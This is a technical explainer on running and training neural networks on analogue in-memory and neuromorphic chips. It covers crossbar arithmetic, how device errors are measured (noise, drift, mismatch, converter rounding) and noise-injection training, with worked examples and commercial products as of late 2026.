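# Training neural networks on neuromorphic, analogue and other non-digital hardware: reliability and safety

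## What these chips are and how a network runs on them

An ordinary processor runs a neural network as arithmetic on binary numbers. It fetches them from memory, multiplies and adds them, and sends the results back. Some chips do the same work with physical quantities instead, such as the current through a tiny device, the intensity of light or the timing of a pulse. The idea goes back at least to Frank Rosenblatt's hardware version of the perceptron, an early neural network, which Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) date to 1957 in *Training of Physical Neural Networks*. Interest has returned because of energy use. In a conventional computer the processor and the memory are separate, and Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026), in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*, identify the traffic between them as a growing limit on speed and efficiency. A chip that computes inside its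 memory avoids much of that traffic, but its results are no longer exact. This changes how engineers train and test a network for the chip, and how much anyone can promise about what it will do.

### The arithmetic of a network

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector) and produces another list, in which each number is a weighted sum of all the inputs. The layer's weights form a grid, or matrix, with a row for each input and a column for each output, so all the sums can be calculated as one matrix-vector product. A simple non-linear function then acts on each sum, for instance by replacing negative values with zero, and the results go to the next layer. The matrix-vector products make up most of the computation. Taner Ozcelik, chief executive of the analogue chip company Mythic, put them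 at 95% of the problem in an interview with Harold (2026), *Mythic and Videantis*.

Running a finished network is called inference. Training is the search for good weights. It starts with a loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers. The gradient lists the slope of the loss for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose a little. Moving every weight a small step against its slope lowers the loss. This update is written θ → θ − μ·∂L/∂θ, where θ stands for the weights, L for the loss and μ for the step size.

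Backpropagation is the standard way to compute all those slopes at once. It runs the network forward, then uses the chain rule to work back from the last layer to the first. At each layer, it multiplies the errors by the same weight matrix used in the forward run, with its rows and columns swapped.

### Multiplying with a crossbar

A crossbar is a grid of wires with an adjustable resistive device at each crossing. The device's conductance, or how easily it passes current, stores the weight. The device can be resistive memory (RRAM), in which a voltage forms or breaks a conducting filament; phase-change memory (PCM), in which heat switches a material between a crystalline and a disordered state; or a flash memory cell, which holds trapped charge.

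The inputs arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the device at row i and column j passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, which is a multiplication. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into one column wire add up. The current at the end of column j is therefore

I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i,

which is the matrix-vector product, as *Emerging Nonvolatile Memories for Machine Learning* (2023) derives it from these two laws. Every multiplication and every addition happens at the same moment. Engineers call this analogue in-memory computing, and the proposal dates from 1961, according to *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* (2023).

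Conductances cannot be negative, but weights often are, so designers usually give each weight two devices on neighbouring columns and subtract one current from the other. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) writes this as W = β(G⁺ − G⁻), where G⁺ and G⁻ are the two conductances and β is a scaling factor. The second device takes up extra chip area.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs:

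- output 1 = 0.5 × input 1 − 1.0 × input 2
- output 2 = 2.0 × input 1 + 1.5 × input 2

Let 10 microsiemens (µS, a unit of conductance) stand for a weight of 1, and let 2 µS be the lowest value a device can hold. The four weights then need eight devices:

| Weight | Value | G⁺ (µS) | G⁻ (µS) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| input 1 to output 1 | 0.5 | 7 | 2 |
| input 2 to output 1 | −1.0 | 2 | 12 |
| input 1 to output 2 | 2.0 | 22 | 2 |
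| input 2 to output 2 | 1.5 | 17 | 2 |

With 0.2 volts on row 1 and 0.3 volts on row 2, the positive column for output 1 carries 0.2 × 7 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.0 microamperes, and the negative column carries 0.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 4.0. The difference is −2.0, and dividing by 10 µS per unit of weight gives −0.20. For output 2, the columns carry 9.5 and 1.0, so the difference is 8.5 and the result is 0.85. Both results match the formulas.

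But if the device meant to hold 12 µS actually holds 11 µS, output 1 becomes −0.17. An 8% error in one of the eight devices causes a 15% error in the output, because the subtraction leaves a small number without reducing the absolute error.

Pairs help with some faults. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses* lists as an advantage that the two devices age together, so their common drift cancels. This holds if both devices shift by the same amount; adding 1 µS to every device in the table changes neither output. Proportional drift does not cancel, so reducing every conductance by 10% also reduces both outputs by 10%.

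The crossbar also needs converters to turn digital inputs into voltages and the column currents back into digital numbers. These converters can use more energy and area than the analogue computation they serve, a problem that Ulmann and colleagues call the "ADC wall", after the analogue-to-digital converter. Keeping the signal analogue from one layer to the next would avoid this overhead, but errors would then pass between layers with no digital step to correct them.

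### Analogue, neuromorphic and physical

People use these three words loosely, and a buyer can easily take one for another.

An analogue machine represents numbers as the sizes of physical quantities. This does not imply that it can compute more than a digital one. Ulmann and colleagues explain that analogue machines that tolerate small disturbances can compute exactly the same things as digital machines, and that the apparent exceptions depend on infinitely precise constants, which no real device could hold.

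"Neuromorphic" means that a chip's design imitates nervous systems. Most such chips compute with spikes, brief pulses whose timing carries information. Many are fully digital, though *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (2025), a tutorial on building the digital kind, acknowledges that the word commonly makes people think of analogue computing. IBM's TrueNorth of 2014, Intel's Loihi 2 and the SpiNNaker2 chip all store their weights as bits in on-chip memory (SRAM). BrainScaleS-2, from Heidelberg University, combines analogue neuron circuits with digital parts, which makes it a mixed-signal chip. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) uses the term more broadly, to include HERMES, an IBM research chip made of 64 phase-change crossbar cores. The figures below come from that paper's comparison, which also includes Nvidia's H100,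 a conventional graphics processor (GPU).

| Chip | Signals | Weights held in | Trillion operations per second per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loihi 2 | digital | SRAM | 15 |
| SpiNNaker2 | digital | SRAM | 6.4 |
| BrainScaleS-2 | mixed | SRAM | 0.009 |
| HERMES | mixed | phase-change devices | 2.48 (high precision) or 9.76 (low) |
| Nvidia H100 | digital | external memory | 5.65 |

These numbers mix manufacturing generations and kinds of operation, so they allow only a rough comparison. They still suggest that analogue chips aren't always more energy-efficient than digital ones. HERMES is more efficient than the H100 when HERMES runs in its low-precision mode, but less efficient in its high-precision mode, so the saving comes partly from accepting a less exact answer.

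"Physical neural network" is the widest term. Momeni and colleagues define it as a physical system with adjustable weights, at least partly analogue, that people can train to do a computing task. The term includes crossbars, whose hardware reproduces the operations of a digital network one by one. It also includes systems that don't reproduce those operations but use a natural process, such as light scattering or a plate vibrating, which training adjusts to suit the task. *Training of physical neural networks* (Momeni, Rahmani and Scellier, 2025), the published version of the review, still described the field as confined to small laboratory demonstrations.

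That description may already understate what optical hardware can do. In April 2026 Lumai (2026), a company that grew out of research at Oxford, announced a server that uses light for the core mathematics and digital parts for control, and runs language models of 8 and 70 billion parameters in real time. The company claims energy savings of up to 90% but makes no claim about training.

### Three places to train

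Networks for these chips are most commonly trained in software. Engineers build a digital model of the hardware, train the weights on that model and write the final values to the chip. This method is fast, needs no laboratory and can be repeated by others, but the model may leave out detector noise, misalignment or manufacturing flaws. Momeni and colleagues report that an approximate model with added random noise is often good enough for hardware without strong non-linearities or defects.

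In-the-loop training uses the real chip, with all its faults, to compute the outputs, while a digital computer works out how to change the weights. *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm* (2021) presented a version called physics-aware training, in which the physical system performs the forward pass and a digital model supplies the gradient. The model can be fairly crude, since its gradient only has to point in roughly the right direction. But training requires the use of a particular device, and goes no faster than that device can accept new settings.

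With on-chip training, the weights change step by step inside the hardware. Suppose the right answers for the small crossbar above were 0 and 1, so that its outputs of −0.20 and 0.85 are off by −0.20 and −0.15. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, its slope for each weight is the weight's input times the error at its output. For the weight of −1.0, the slope is 0.3 × −0.20 = −0.06. A step size of 0.5 moves that weight to −0.97, so the device at 12 µS has to go down to 11.7 µS. Ulmann and colleagues note that real devices respond non-linearly to programming pulses, and respond differently when conductance is raised than when it is lowered, which makes such a small change hard to deliver.

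The backward pass can use the same crossbar. The chip applies the errors as voltages to the columns and reads the currents on the rows, which multiplies the errors by the transpose of the weight matrix. Input 1 receives 0.5 × −0.20 + 2.0 × −0.15 = −0.40, which goes to the previous layer. *Fast offset corrected in-memory training* describes this backward multiplication as the extra operation that training fully in memory requires. Any mismatch between devices then distorts the gradient as well as the output.

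Digital chips can train on-chip too. *Spiking Neural Networks for Communication Systems* (2026) lists Loihi, Loihi 2, SpiNNaker and the commercial Akida as digital systems that support it, and TrueNorth among those whose networks must be trained elsewhere. According to Katti and colleagues, most neuromorphic processors still use weights trained on a GPU, because this keeps the chip simple and lets developers use mature tools.

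### Products in late 2026

Most commercial analogue chips are for inference. A network is trained rarely but runs inference for every query, and Ulmann and colleagues estimate that, at scale, inference can account for more than 90% of energy and cost. Nearly everything known about these products comes from the companies that sell them.

In May 2026 TetraMem, a Silicon Valley firm, announced that it had made and begun to validate the MLX200, a chip with RRAM crossbars built on a 22-nanometre process. It planned to ship evaluation kits in the second half of the year, for uses such as voice processing and wearable devices. RRAM-Info's *Tetramem* reports that by August the firm had also sent a 12-nanometre design, the MLX300, to be manufactured. TetraMem calls it the first of its kind at that size.

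Mythic uses flash memory, and the chip it already sells, the Mythic M1, delivers 25 trillion operations per second at three to four watts by the company's figures, or roughly 6 to 8 trillion per second per watt. For its next generation, Mythic chose memory cells from a subsidiary of Microchip. Microchip (2026) lists up to 8 bits per cell, ten years' data retention and 100,000 write cycles. It says the cells will let Mythic reach 120 trillion operations per second per watt, with a target of up to 100 times the energy efficiency of a GPU. The 120 trillion figure is about 21 times the H100's peak figure in the table above, so the hundredfold target must rest on some other comparison, but Microchip names neither a GPU nor a workload. A training run that rewrote every cell at every step would reach the write limit after 100,000 steps, while a chip that receives finished weights a few times a year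 would stay far below it.

According to Mythic's *Analog Era, Scaled Up*, the company's next chip, due in 2027, pairs an analogue die for the matrix work with a digital die for control and everything else. Ozcelik explained this split in the interview with Harold by saying that the analogue part is "a matrix multiplier at the moment".

The AX100, from the Chinese company Anatrix, instead solves matrix equations: given A and b, it finds the x for which Ax = b. In circuits of this type, amplifiers feed the crossbar's outputs back into it until the currents balance, and the voltages at that point give x. Global Times, relaying a report in Science and Technology Daily, wrote in November 2026 that the chip had completed tape-out (the handover of a finished design for manufacture) in October and had solved an equation in under 100 nanoseconds. The company also says that a method tested with the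 chip cut the computation needed to update two models' parameters by 92% and 56%. Both models were small, with 2.93 and 2.72 million parameters according to *世界首颗* ("World's First"), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The chip contributes to training by solving the equations of a method that uses the curvature of the loss as well as its slope. Some equations magnify small errors in the conductances into large errors in the answer, so the chip's accuracy matters as well as its speed.

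### Predictability and verifiability

Honda and Mythic plan to develop an analogue chip for driver assistance and automated driving, with prototypes in test vehicles by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Carmakers have to know that the chip in each vehicle will behave like the one in the laboratory, so good average accuracy is not enough.

A system is predictable if the same input gives the same output on every copy and every day. Digital hardware easily comes close to this because the weights are stored in a file that copies exactly, and two processors that run it differ at most by small rounding effects. On analogue hardware, the effective weights are conductances, which differ from chip to chip. Ulmann and colleagues conclude that one cannot simply train a network once and copy its weights between analogue chips. The network needs training, or at least fine-tuning, on the system that will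 run it, and may need recalibration later as the weights drift.

In the crossbar example, suppose a car brakes whenever output 1 falls below −0.18. The chip whose device holds 12 µS computes −0.20, so the car brakes. A second chip is loaded from the same file, but its corresponding device holds 11 µS. It computes −0.17, so the car does not brake.

A system is verifiable if someone other than its developer can check a claim about how it behaves. An auditor who has a digital network's weights and test data can rerun the tests. For an analogue chip, a weight file gives only the intended weights, and a test result applies only to the chip tested, at the time of the test. Training in software leaves a model and a procedure that outsiders can repeat, which Momeni and colleagues count among its advantages over delicate physical set-ups. After on-chip training there may be no weight file, so an auditor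 would have to measure the weights device by device, with instruments that add some noise. Digital neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 largely avoid this problem because their weights are bits that anyone with access can read and copy exactly.

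## Measuring the errors of a chip

An engineer who wants to train a network for an analogue chip needs an error model: a set of formulas, with measured numbers in them, that lets software imitate how the chip strays from exact arithmetic. Anyone judging the finished system needs the same numbers. The usual starting point is the crossbar equation with an error added to each part. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, write the output currents as

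i = (G + δG)(v + δv) + δi.

The matrix G holds the conductances, and the vector v holds the input voltages. Their errors are δG and δv, and δi is the error of the readout circuits and converters. The total error in the product G·v is roughly δG·v + G·δv + δi. Conductance errors therefore have no effect when the inputs are zero, but readout errors remain.

A single measurement combines read noise, programming noise and mismatch between devices. To separate them, the engineer writes the same value to many devices, many times, and reads each device many times after each write. Averaging those reads removes read noise. The remaining spread between writes to one device is programming noise, and the spread between the devices' averages is mismatch.

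In *3-D Crosspoint (3DXP) Memory Arrays With Subthreshold Operation*, Carletti, Farronato and colleagues (2025) measured the errors of 16 phase-change devices, using 100 write cycles and 100 reads per data point. In the high-conductance state, which passes about 100 nanoamperes (nA), the current varied between devices with a standard deviation (the typical size of a random error) of 74 nA. It also varied by about 20% between repeated writes to one device. When the team read back every write and corrected it, the variation fell to 6.4 nA between devices and about 8 nA between writes. Repeated reads still varied by 14 nA, or 15%, which more careful writing can't remove.

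### Fixed at manufacture

Device mismatch comes from small differences in shape and material between devices. A simple model multiplies the nominal conductance of device k by 1 + ε_k, where ε_k never changes. For RRAM, *Design Space Exploration for ReRAM-based Architectures to Address Scaling Non-idealities* (2026) cites a log-normal model of resistance, in which a few devices have resistances far from the rest. The same paper models the current through a device as a hyperbolic sine of the voltage, so doubling the voltage more than doubles the current. Checking each write removes most of the mismatch, as in Carletti's experiment.

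Process variation also affects the transistors in the readout circuits. If the correct output of column i is y, the chip outputs about a_i·y + b_i, where the gain a_i and offset b_i are specific to that column. The engineer applies known inputs, fits a straight line to each column's outputs and corrects for the gain and offset digitally. The standard crossbar model in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads* (Rasch, Mackin et al., 2023) includes a scale and an offset for each column for this purpose. The measured values apply to only one chip, so a guarantee for a whole production line needs bounds on a_i and b_i.

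Some devices are stuck, meaning that programming doesn't change their conductance. Engineers can find them by writing a high value and then a low one, and reading the device after each write. The error is the stuck conductance minus the intended one. Rasch's IBM team simulated such faults in eleven networks, and even the most fragile tolerated 0.27% of devices stuck at zero. With devices stuck at the maximum or at random values, as few as 0.02% noticeably hurt some large image classifiers. In an array of 512 × 512 weights with one active device each, 0.02% is about 52 devices. IBM Research likewise reports that devices stuck at high resistance do less harm than those stuck at low resistance. If engineers know where a stuck device is, they can work around it with spare devices.

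Wires have resistance, so a device far along a wire receives less voltage than the chip applies. If each of N devices on a column passes a current i, and each piece of wire between neighbours has resistance r, the farthest device loses about r·i·N(N+1)/2, which roughly quadruples when N doubles. For example, a 12 µS device passes 2.4 microamperes at 0.2 volts. If r is 1 ohm, the loss is 5 millivolts (2.5% of the voltage) with 64 such devices and 20 millivolts (10%) with 128.

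The line resistance is fixed, but the voltage loss also depends on how many inputs are active, so no single correction factor removes it. Lower currents reduce the loss. Carletti and colleagues simulated arrays of up to 512 × 512 devices with line resistances up to 20 ohms and found an accuracy loss below 0.1%. In the model of Rasch and colleagues, which is calibrated to higher-current phase-change hardware, the voltage loss had to be 11.7 times larger to raise the overall multiplication error from 15% to 20%.

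### Fixed at each write

Programming noise arises because the physical change inside a device is partly random. The engineer measures it by writing a range of target values to many devices and recording how far each one lands from its target. For phase-change memory, Rasch and colleagues give its standard deviation, in µS, as

σ_P = 0.263 + 1.965x − 1.173x²,

where x is the target conductance divided by the maximum. If the maximum is 25 µS, a 12 µS device has a σ_P of 0.94 µS. The slip from 12 to 11 µS in the crossbar example above is therefore an ordinary event: more than a quarter of devices would miss by at least that much in one direction or the other. A 2 µS device has a smaller error, 0.41 µS, but this is 21% of its value.

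Using more write pulses can set a device's conductance more precisely. Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, pulsed 32 RRAM devices repeatedly until each came within a set tolerance of its target. A tolerance of 2% took 11 pulses on average and left a standard deviation below 1 µS, while a tolerance of 0.2% took 89 pulses and left one below 0.1 µS. The extra precision is of limited use because the conductance relaxes just after writing, and read noise in similar devices is 0.2% to 2% of the target. Other RRAM chips are much less precise. *HARP* (2026) uses chip measurements to justify a programming variation of 5% to 10% of the maximum conductance.

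The error introduced by writing weights to the chip stays the same until the next write, so a test of the chip includes it. Writing the weights again produces a different error, even if the engineer loads the same weight file, so the old test result no longer fully applies.

### New at every read

Random telegraph noise occurs when a defect in the material captures and releases an electric charge, making the conductance jump between two levels. If the jump has size Δg and the device spends a fraction p of its time at the lower level, the standard deviation of the conductance is Δg·√(p(1−p)). A recording of the current over time shows two distinct levels.

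Many defects acting at different speeds produce 1/f noise, whose power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f. Slow fluctuations are therefore stronger than fast ones, and a longer recording finds more noise. The phase-change formula that Rasch and colleagues use is

σ_read(t) = g·Q·√ln((t + T)/2T), with Q = 0.0088·x^(−0.65), capped at 0.2,

where g is the target conductance, t the time since writing and T the duration of one read, 250 nanoseconds. For the 12 µS device, this gives 5.4% of the target after a second and 7.2% after a day.

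Calibration can't remove read noise, because its next value is unknown. Averaging n independent reads divides the noise by √n but takes more time and energy. *Characterization and Programming Algorithm of Phase Change Memory Cells* measured the effect of averaging over successive samples and over neighbouring cells that work together. Averaging over time reduces 1/f noise less, because reads taken close together share the same slow fluctuation.

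Rasch's simulations draw the slow part of the noise once and hold it for the whole test set, but draw new fast noise for each multiplication. On a real chip, too, a fluctuation that takes a day looks like a fixed error during a one-minute test. The test result is repeatable at the time but may be different the next morning.

### Changing with time and temperature

In phase-change memory the disordered material slowly relaxes after writing, and its conductance falls. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory* (2019) gives the standard law:

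g(t) = g(t₀)·(t/t₀)^(−ν).

Here t₀ is the time of the first reading after the write, and ν is the drift coefficient. The engineer reads the device repeatedly over hours or days and plots conductance against time on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line whose downward slope is ν.

From measurements on a large IBM array, Rasch and colleagues set the mean ν between 0.049 and 0.1 depending on the stored value, with a standard deviation between devices of 0.008 to 0.045. Low conductances have the higher values of both. A newer IBM device design does far better. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, added a thin conducting layer that carries most of the reading current past the disordered material, and measured a median ν of 0.006 in one version. With t₀ at 20 seconds, as in Rasch's model, the law gives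 these losses:

| ν | Lost after 1 day | Lost after 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.006 | 5% | 7% |
| 0.049 | 34% | 44% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 69% |

A chip can easily correct a uniform loss, even one of 44%, by measuring the common factor with known inputs and scaling the results back up. A spread in ν changes the weights relative to one another, so no common factor can restore them. *AnalogNets* (2021) makes the same distinction, between a global part that digital scaling can largely compensate for and a device-to-device part that it can't.

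In the small crossbar, output 1 should be −0.20. If all four of its devices drift with ν = 0.049 for 30 days, the raw output falls to −0.11, and dividing by the remaining 56% restores −0.20. If instead the 7 µS device has ν = 0.041 and the 12 µS device has ν = 0.057, each one standard deviation from the mean, the same correction gives −0.154. This is an error of 23%, and the car no longer brakes because the output is not below the braking threshold of −0.18.

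For a small spread σ_ν, the relative error left in each weight after correction is about σ_ν·ln(t/t₀). Even the lowest spread, 0.008, leaves an error of 7% after a day and 9% after a month. Part of the spread depends on the stored value. Carletti and colleagues found a ν of about 0.08 in the low-conductance state and 0.04 in the high-conductance state.

In flash, the current drifts upward instead, because charge leaks from the cell and lowers the voltage at which its transistor turns on. In *Mitigating the Impact of Retention Loss on Inference Accuracy*, Brazzini, Filippeschi and colleagues (2026) programmed cells to currents between 0.4 and 80 nA and measured them again after 10, 30 and 60 days at room temperature. They modelled the logarithm of the new current as a linear function of the logarithm of the old one, plus a random term for each cell. Changing the read voltage corrects most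 of the average shift but leaves the random term.

Temperature changes conductance faster than drift does. In the disordered state, conductance is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is the activation energy. Engineers find E by measuring the conductance of the same device at several temperatures. Syed and colleagues report 0.29 electronvolts for the disordered material and about 0.10 for their devices with the added layer. With these values, warming from 25 to 35 °C raises conductance by 44% in the disordered material and by 13% in the devices with the layer. High-conductance states respond less, so a temperature change also alters the weights relative to one another, and a test at 25 °C does not measure how the chip behaves at 35 °C.

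### Rounding and clipping in the converters

A converter has a limited number of levels within a limited range. Wu, Gokmen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Analog Training Scale*, describe both directions of conversion with one formula, the saturating quantizer:

Q(z) = −C + Δ·clip(round((z + C)/Δ), 0, K), with Δ = 2C/K.

The range runs from −C to C and contains K steps of size Δ. "Round" picks the nearest level, and "clip" replaces anything outside the range with the nearest end. With C = 10 and K = 14, which is roughly a 4-bit converter, each step is 1.43. A signal of 3.6 becomes 4.29, and a signal of 12 becomes 10. Rounding errors have a standard deviation of about Δ/√12, which is 0.41 here. For a fixed K, a wider range clips fewer signals but has coarser steps.

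The formula always gives the same output for the same input. Real converters add their own noise, offset and curvature, and engineers often express the combined effect as a lower "effective" number of bits. Calibration can choose a good range and correct an offset, but it can't recover information lost to rounding or clipping.

A chip's errors harm some networks more than others. Many designs share one converter range and one weight scale across an array, because separate ranges for each column need circuitry about as large as the converter. A few large outputs then make the converter's steps coarse for all the others, and a few large weights squeeze the rest into a small part of the conductance range, where device errors are larger relative to the weights. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (Karfakis and Gupta, 2026) simulated RRAM arrays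 with 6-bit converters one day after the weights were written. The accuracy of an image classifier, ViT-B/16, fell from 84.5% to 37.4%. Centring the inputs around zero and spreading out the large values with a mathematical rotation, which the digital part of the chip later reverses, raised accuracy to 82.9% on the same simulated hardware without retraining. An error figure measured with random test matrices may therefore be a poor predictor of a particular network's accuracy.

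### The error of one dot product

We can combine these formulas for a single column with 512 inputs, where weights and inputs are scaled so that the largest possible value of each is 1. If each input has size 0.5 and the weights vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, the correct output is typically about 0.25 × 0.5 × √512 = 2.8 in size.

*Heterogeneous Mapping for Analog In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (2026) sets programming noise at 0.023 of the weight range, a value calibrated to phase-change measurements. If that range is 1, the error in the sum is 0.023 × 0.5 × √512 = 0.26. The other settings below come from Rasch and colleagues: short-term read noise of 0.0175·√(Σ|w|x²), where w and x are the weights and inputs, readout noise of 0.04, and an 8-bit converter with a range of ±10.

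| Source | Standard deviation of the output |
| --- | --- |
| Programming noise | 0.26 |
| Short-term read noise | 0.09 |
| Readout noise | 0.04 |
| 8-bit rounding | 0.02 |
| All four together | 0.28 |

The squares of independent errors add, so the total error, 0.28, is close to the largest of them and about 10% of a typical output. Repeating the multiplication 100 times and averaging would reduce it only to 0.26, because the programming error is the same every time. A 4-bit converter would raise it to 0.50. A month of unequal drift, at the lowest spread and after correction for the average, would contribute an error of 0.27 and bring the total with an 8-bit converter to 0.39, or 14%. Rasch's full model has an error of about 15%, which the team compares to digital arithmetic with 4-bit numbers.

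### From required accuracy to device specifications

A device maker needs to run this calculation backwards, from the accuracy a network must keep to the error each device may have. The simplest method is to raise the noise in simulation until the network fails. *FCDC* (2026), which proposes an analogue chip built from ferroelectric capacitors, did this with TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters. Perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text, increased by 6.5% when the noise in each cell was 1.5% of full scale, by 13% at 2%, by 60% at 3% and by 439% at 4%.

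If the designer accepts 13%, total noise may reach 2%. If programming takes up 1.5%, all other independent sources together may contribute √(2² − 1.5²) = 1.3%. Designing close to the limit is risky because the curve is steep, and a chip that is slightly worse than average, or slightly older, could perform much worse.

Networks differ widely in how much error they tolerate. When Rasch and colleagues scaled up all phase-change noise together, the image classifier ResNet-18 lost 1% of its normalised accuracy at 1.2 times the measured level, while a recurrent language network did not lose that much until the noise reached three times the measured level. At the same average multiplication error, noise on the inputs and outputs did much more damage than noise on the weights. A specification that covers only the memory devices therefore leaves out some of the most harmful errors. *Robust Heterogeneous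 Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) also ranks converter noise and programming noise ahead of the other sources.

The limits also depend on one another. Wu, Su and Rasch (2026), in *Methods for Setting Device Specifications for Analog In-Memory Computing Inference*, consider the memory window (the gap between the highest and lowest conductance), read noise, programming noise and drift together. Using phase-change memory as an example, they find families of combinations that match floating-point accuracy, so a manufacturer can choose the cheapest one to make. According to IBM Research, lower read noise can improve accuracy even if the memory window shrinks, but accuracy drops sharply once the window becomes too small.

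### Four kinds of memory compared

Electrochemical memory (ECRAM) stores a weight by using a separate terminal to move ions into or out of a channel. This makes its conductance change in more regular steps than that of a device whose filament forms and breaks. *In Situ Quantization with Memory‐Transistor Transfer Unit Based on Electrochemical Random‐Access Memory* reports uniform behaviour over 180 cycles of raising and lowering the conductance, though with pulses of 2 milliseconds at up to 10 volts. *A self-heating electrochemical cell with nine decades of programmable linear resistance* (2025) reports no change in the spread of conductances among 100 devices on one chip over two months.

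The phase-change figures in the table come from Rasch et al. and Syed et al., the RRAM figures from Falcone et al. and *HARP*, and the flash figures from Brazzini et al. The figures describe particular devices under different test conditions.

| Memory | Writing | While stored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase-change | Usually 3–4 bits of effective precision; over 5 in IBM's new design | Conductance falls; mean ν 0.049–0.1, or a median of 0.006 in the new design |
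| RRAM | Error below 0.1 µS after about 89 pulses; 5–10% of maximum in other chips | Relaxes soon after writing; read noise 0.2–2% |
| Flash | Pulses of 100–200 microseconds at 4.6–7.2 volts | Current rises as charge leaks; followed for 60 days |
| Electrochemical | Regular steps, but slow pulses at high voltage | No wider spread after two months |

For a chip that receives finished weights and runs for years, the last column matters most, and two months of data on 100 devices is little evidence on which to base a product. Training on the chip adds other requirements. In *Fast and robust analog in-memory deep neural network training*, Rasch, Carta and colleagues (2024) include endurance and the symmetry of upward and downward steps among the properties that narrow the choice of material.

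## Training in software with the chip's errors simulated

Once engineers have an error model of a chip, they can simulate the chip's errors at every step of training, a method called hardware-aware training. It suits products that train a network once and then load the same weights onto many chips for inference. Training with the real hardware would fit one chip more closely, but would have to be repeated for every chip sold. *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, a 2020 IBM study, argues for the software route because a single training run, based on a rough measurement of the hardware, can serve any number of chips.

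### One training step

Most versions start from a network that already works in ordinary arithmetic. Training then repeats the five steps below, described here as Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) applied them to language models in *Analog Foundation Models*.

1. Round and clip the inputs of each layer as the chip's input converters would. Training can adjust the range.
2. Add a random error to every weight. A weight w becomes w + γ·m·τ, where m is the largest absolute weight in its column, τ is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and γ sets the noise level, usually 0.02 to 0.03.
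3. Multiply the inputs by the noisy weights, and round and clip the results as the output converters would. At the last layer, compute the loss.
4. Run backpropagation from this noisy result. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would block the gradient, so the program computes the gradient as if rounding changed nothing.
5. Throw the noise away and apply the update to the clean weights. Then clip every weight to within α standard deviations of zero, with α between about 2 and 3.5.

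Output 1 of the small crossbar has weights of 0.5 and −1.0, inputs of 0.2 and 0.3, and a right answer of 0. If the random errors are +0.02 and −0.04, the noisy weights are 0.52 and −1.04, and the output is −0.208 instead of the −0.200 that clean weights would give. The slope for the second weight is 0.3 × −0.208 = −0.0624, so a step size of 0.5 moves the clean weight from −1.0 to −0.969. Without noise, it would have moved to −0.970. The noise makes almost no difference in one step, but its effect builds up over thousands of steps with different errors.

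Computing the exact gradient at the noisy weights also requires sending the errors back through those weights, but both IBM teams use the clean weights for that part of step 4. The 2020 team also tried adding noise in the backward pass and found no further improvement.

### Why noise leads to different weights

Write w for the weights and δ for their random errors. If the errors are small, the loss is approximately

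L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + Σ_i g_i δ_i + ½ Σ_ij H_ij δ_i δ_j,

where g_i is the slope of the loss for weight i and H_ij is a second derivative. The diagonal entry H_ii is the curvature for weight i, or how fast the slope itself changes as that weight moves.

Now average over many draws of independent errors with mean zero and variance σ_i². The slope terms vanish because each error is positive as often as negative, and the products of two different errors vanish for the same reason. This leaves

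average loss ≈ L(w) + ½ Σ_i σ_i² H_ii.

Training with noise therefore minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty on curvature. It favours flat solutions, where the loss changes little when the weights move.

Training with simulated errors leads to a higher loss when there is no noise. Suppose a network with one weight has two possible solutions. Solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a curvature of 40, and solution B has a loss of 0.12 and a curvature of 4.

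| Noise σ | Average loss of A | Average loss of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.120 |
| 0.01 | 0.102 | 0.120 |
| 0.05 | 0.150 | 0.125 |

When the simulated noise level is above about 0.033, training leads to B, even though its clean loss is 0.02 higher. If the real chip's noise level is only 0.01, B is the worse choice.

The formula also shows why clipping helps, since one outlier raises σ for every weight that shares its conductance scale. Clipping therefore lowers σ, while noise injection lowers the curvature. The simulated noise is tied to the largest weight because, with noise of a fixed size, training could avoid the penalty by making all the weights bigger, which does not help on a chip with a limited conductance range.

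### Image classifiers on phase-change memory

Murray and Edwards found in 1994 that adding noise to the weights during training makes a small network more tolerant of weight errors, and they discussed its use for analogue hardware. The 2020 IBM study applied the idea to much deeper networks and checked it against physical devices. The team programmed 10,000 phase-change devices to each of 11 conductance levels and took the median spread, 0.94 µS. They divided this by the maximum conductance, 25 µS, and used the result, 3.8% of the largest weight, as the entire noise model for training.

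The team retrained ResNet-32, which has 361,722 weights and sorts the small images in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and ResNet-34, which has about 22 million weights and sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. With simulated programming errors, ResNet-32 reached 93.7% accuracy, compared with 93.87% in ordinary arithmetic. ResNet-34 reached 71.6%, about 6 percentage points more than when trained without noise. On ImageNet, training for 4-bit digital weights did no better than ordinary training, although the devices have roughly 4-bit precision.

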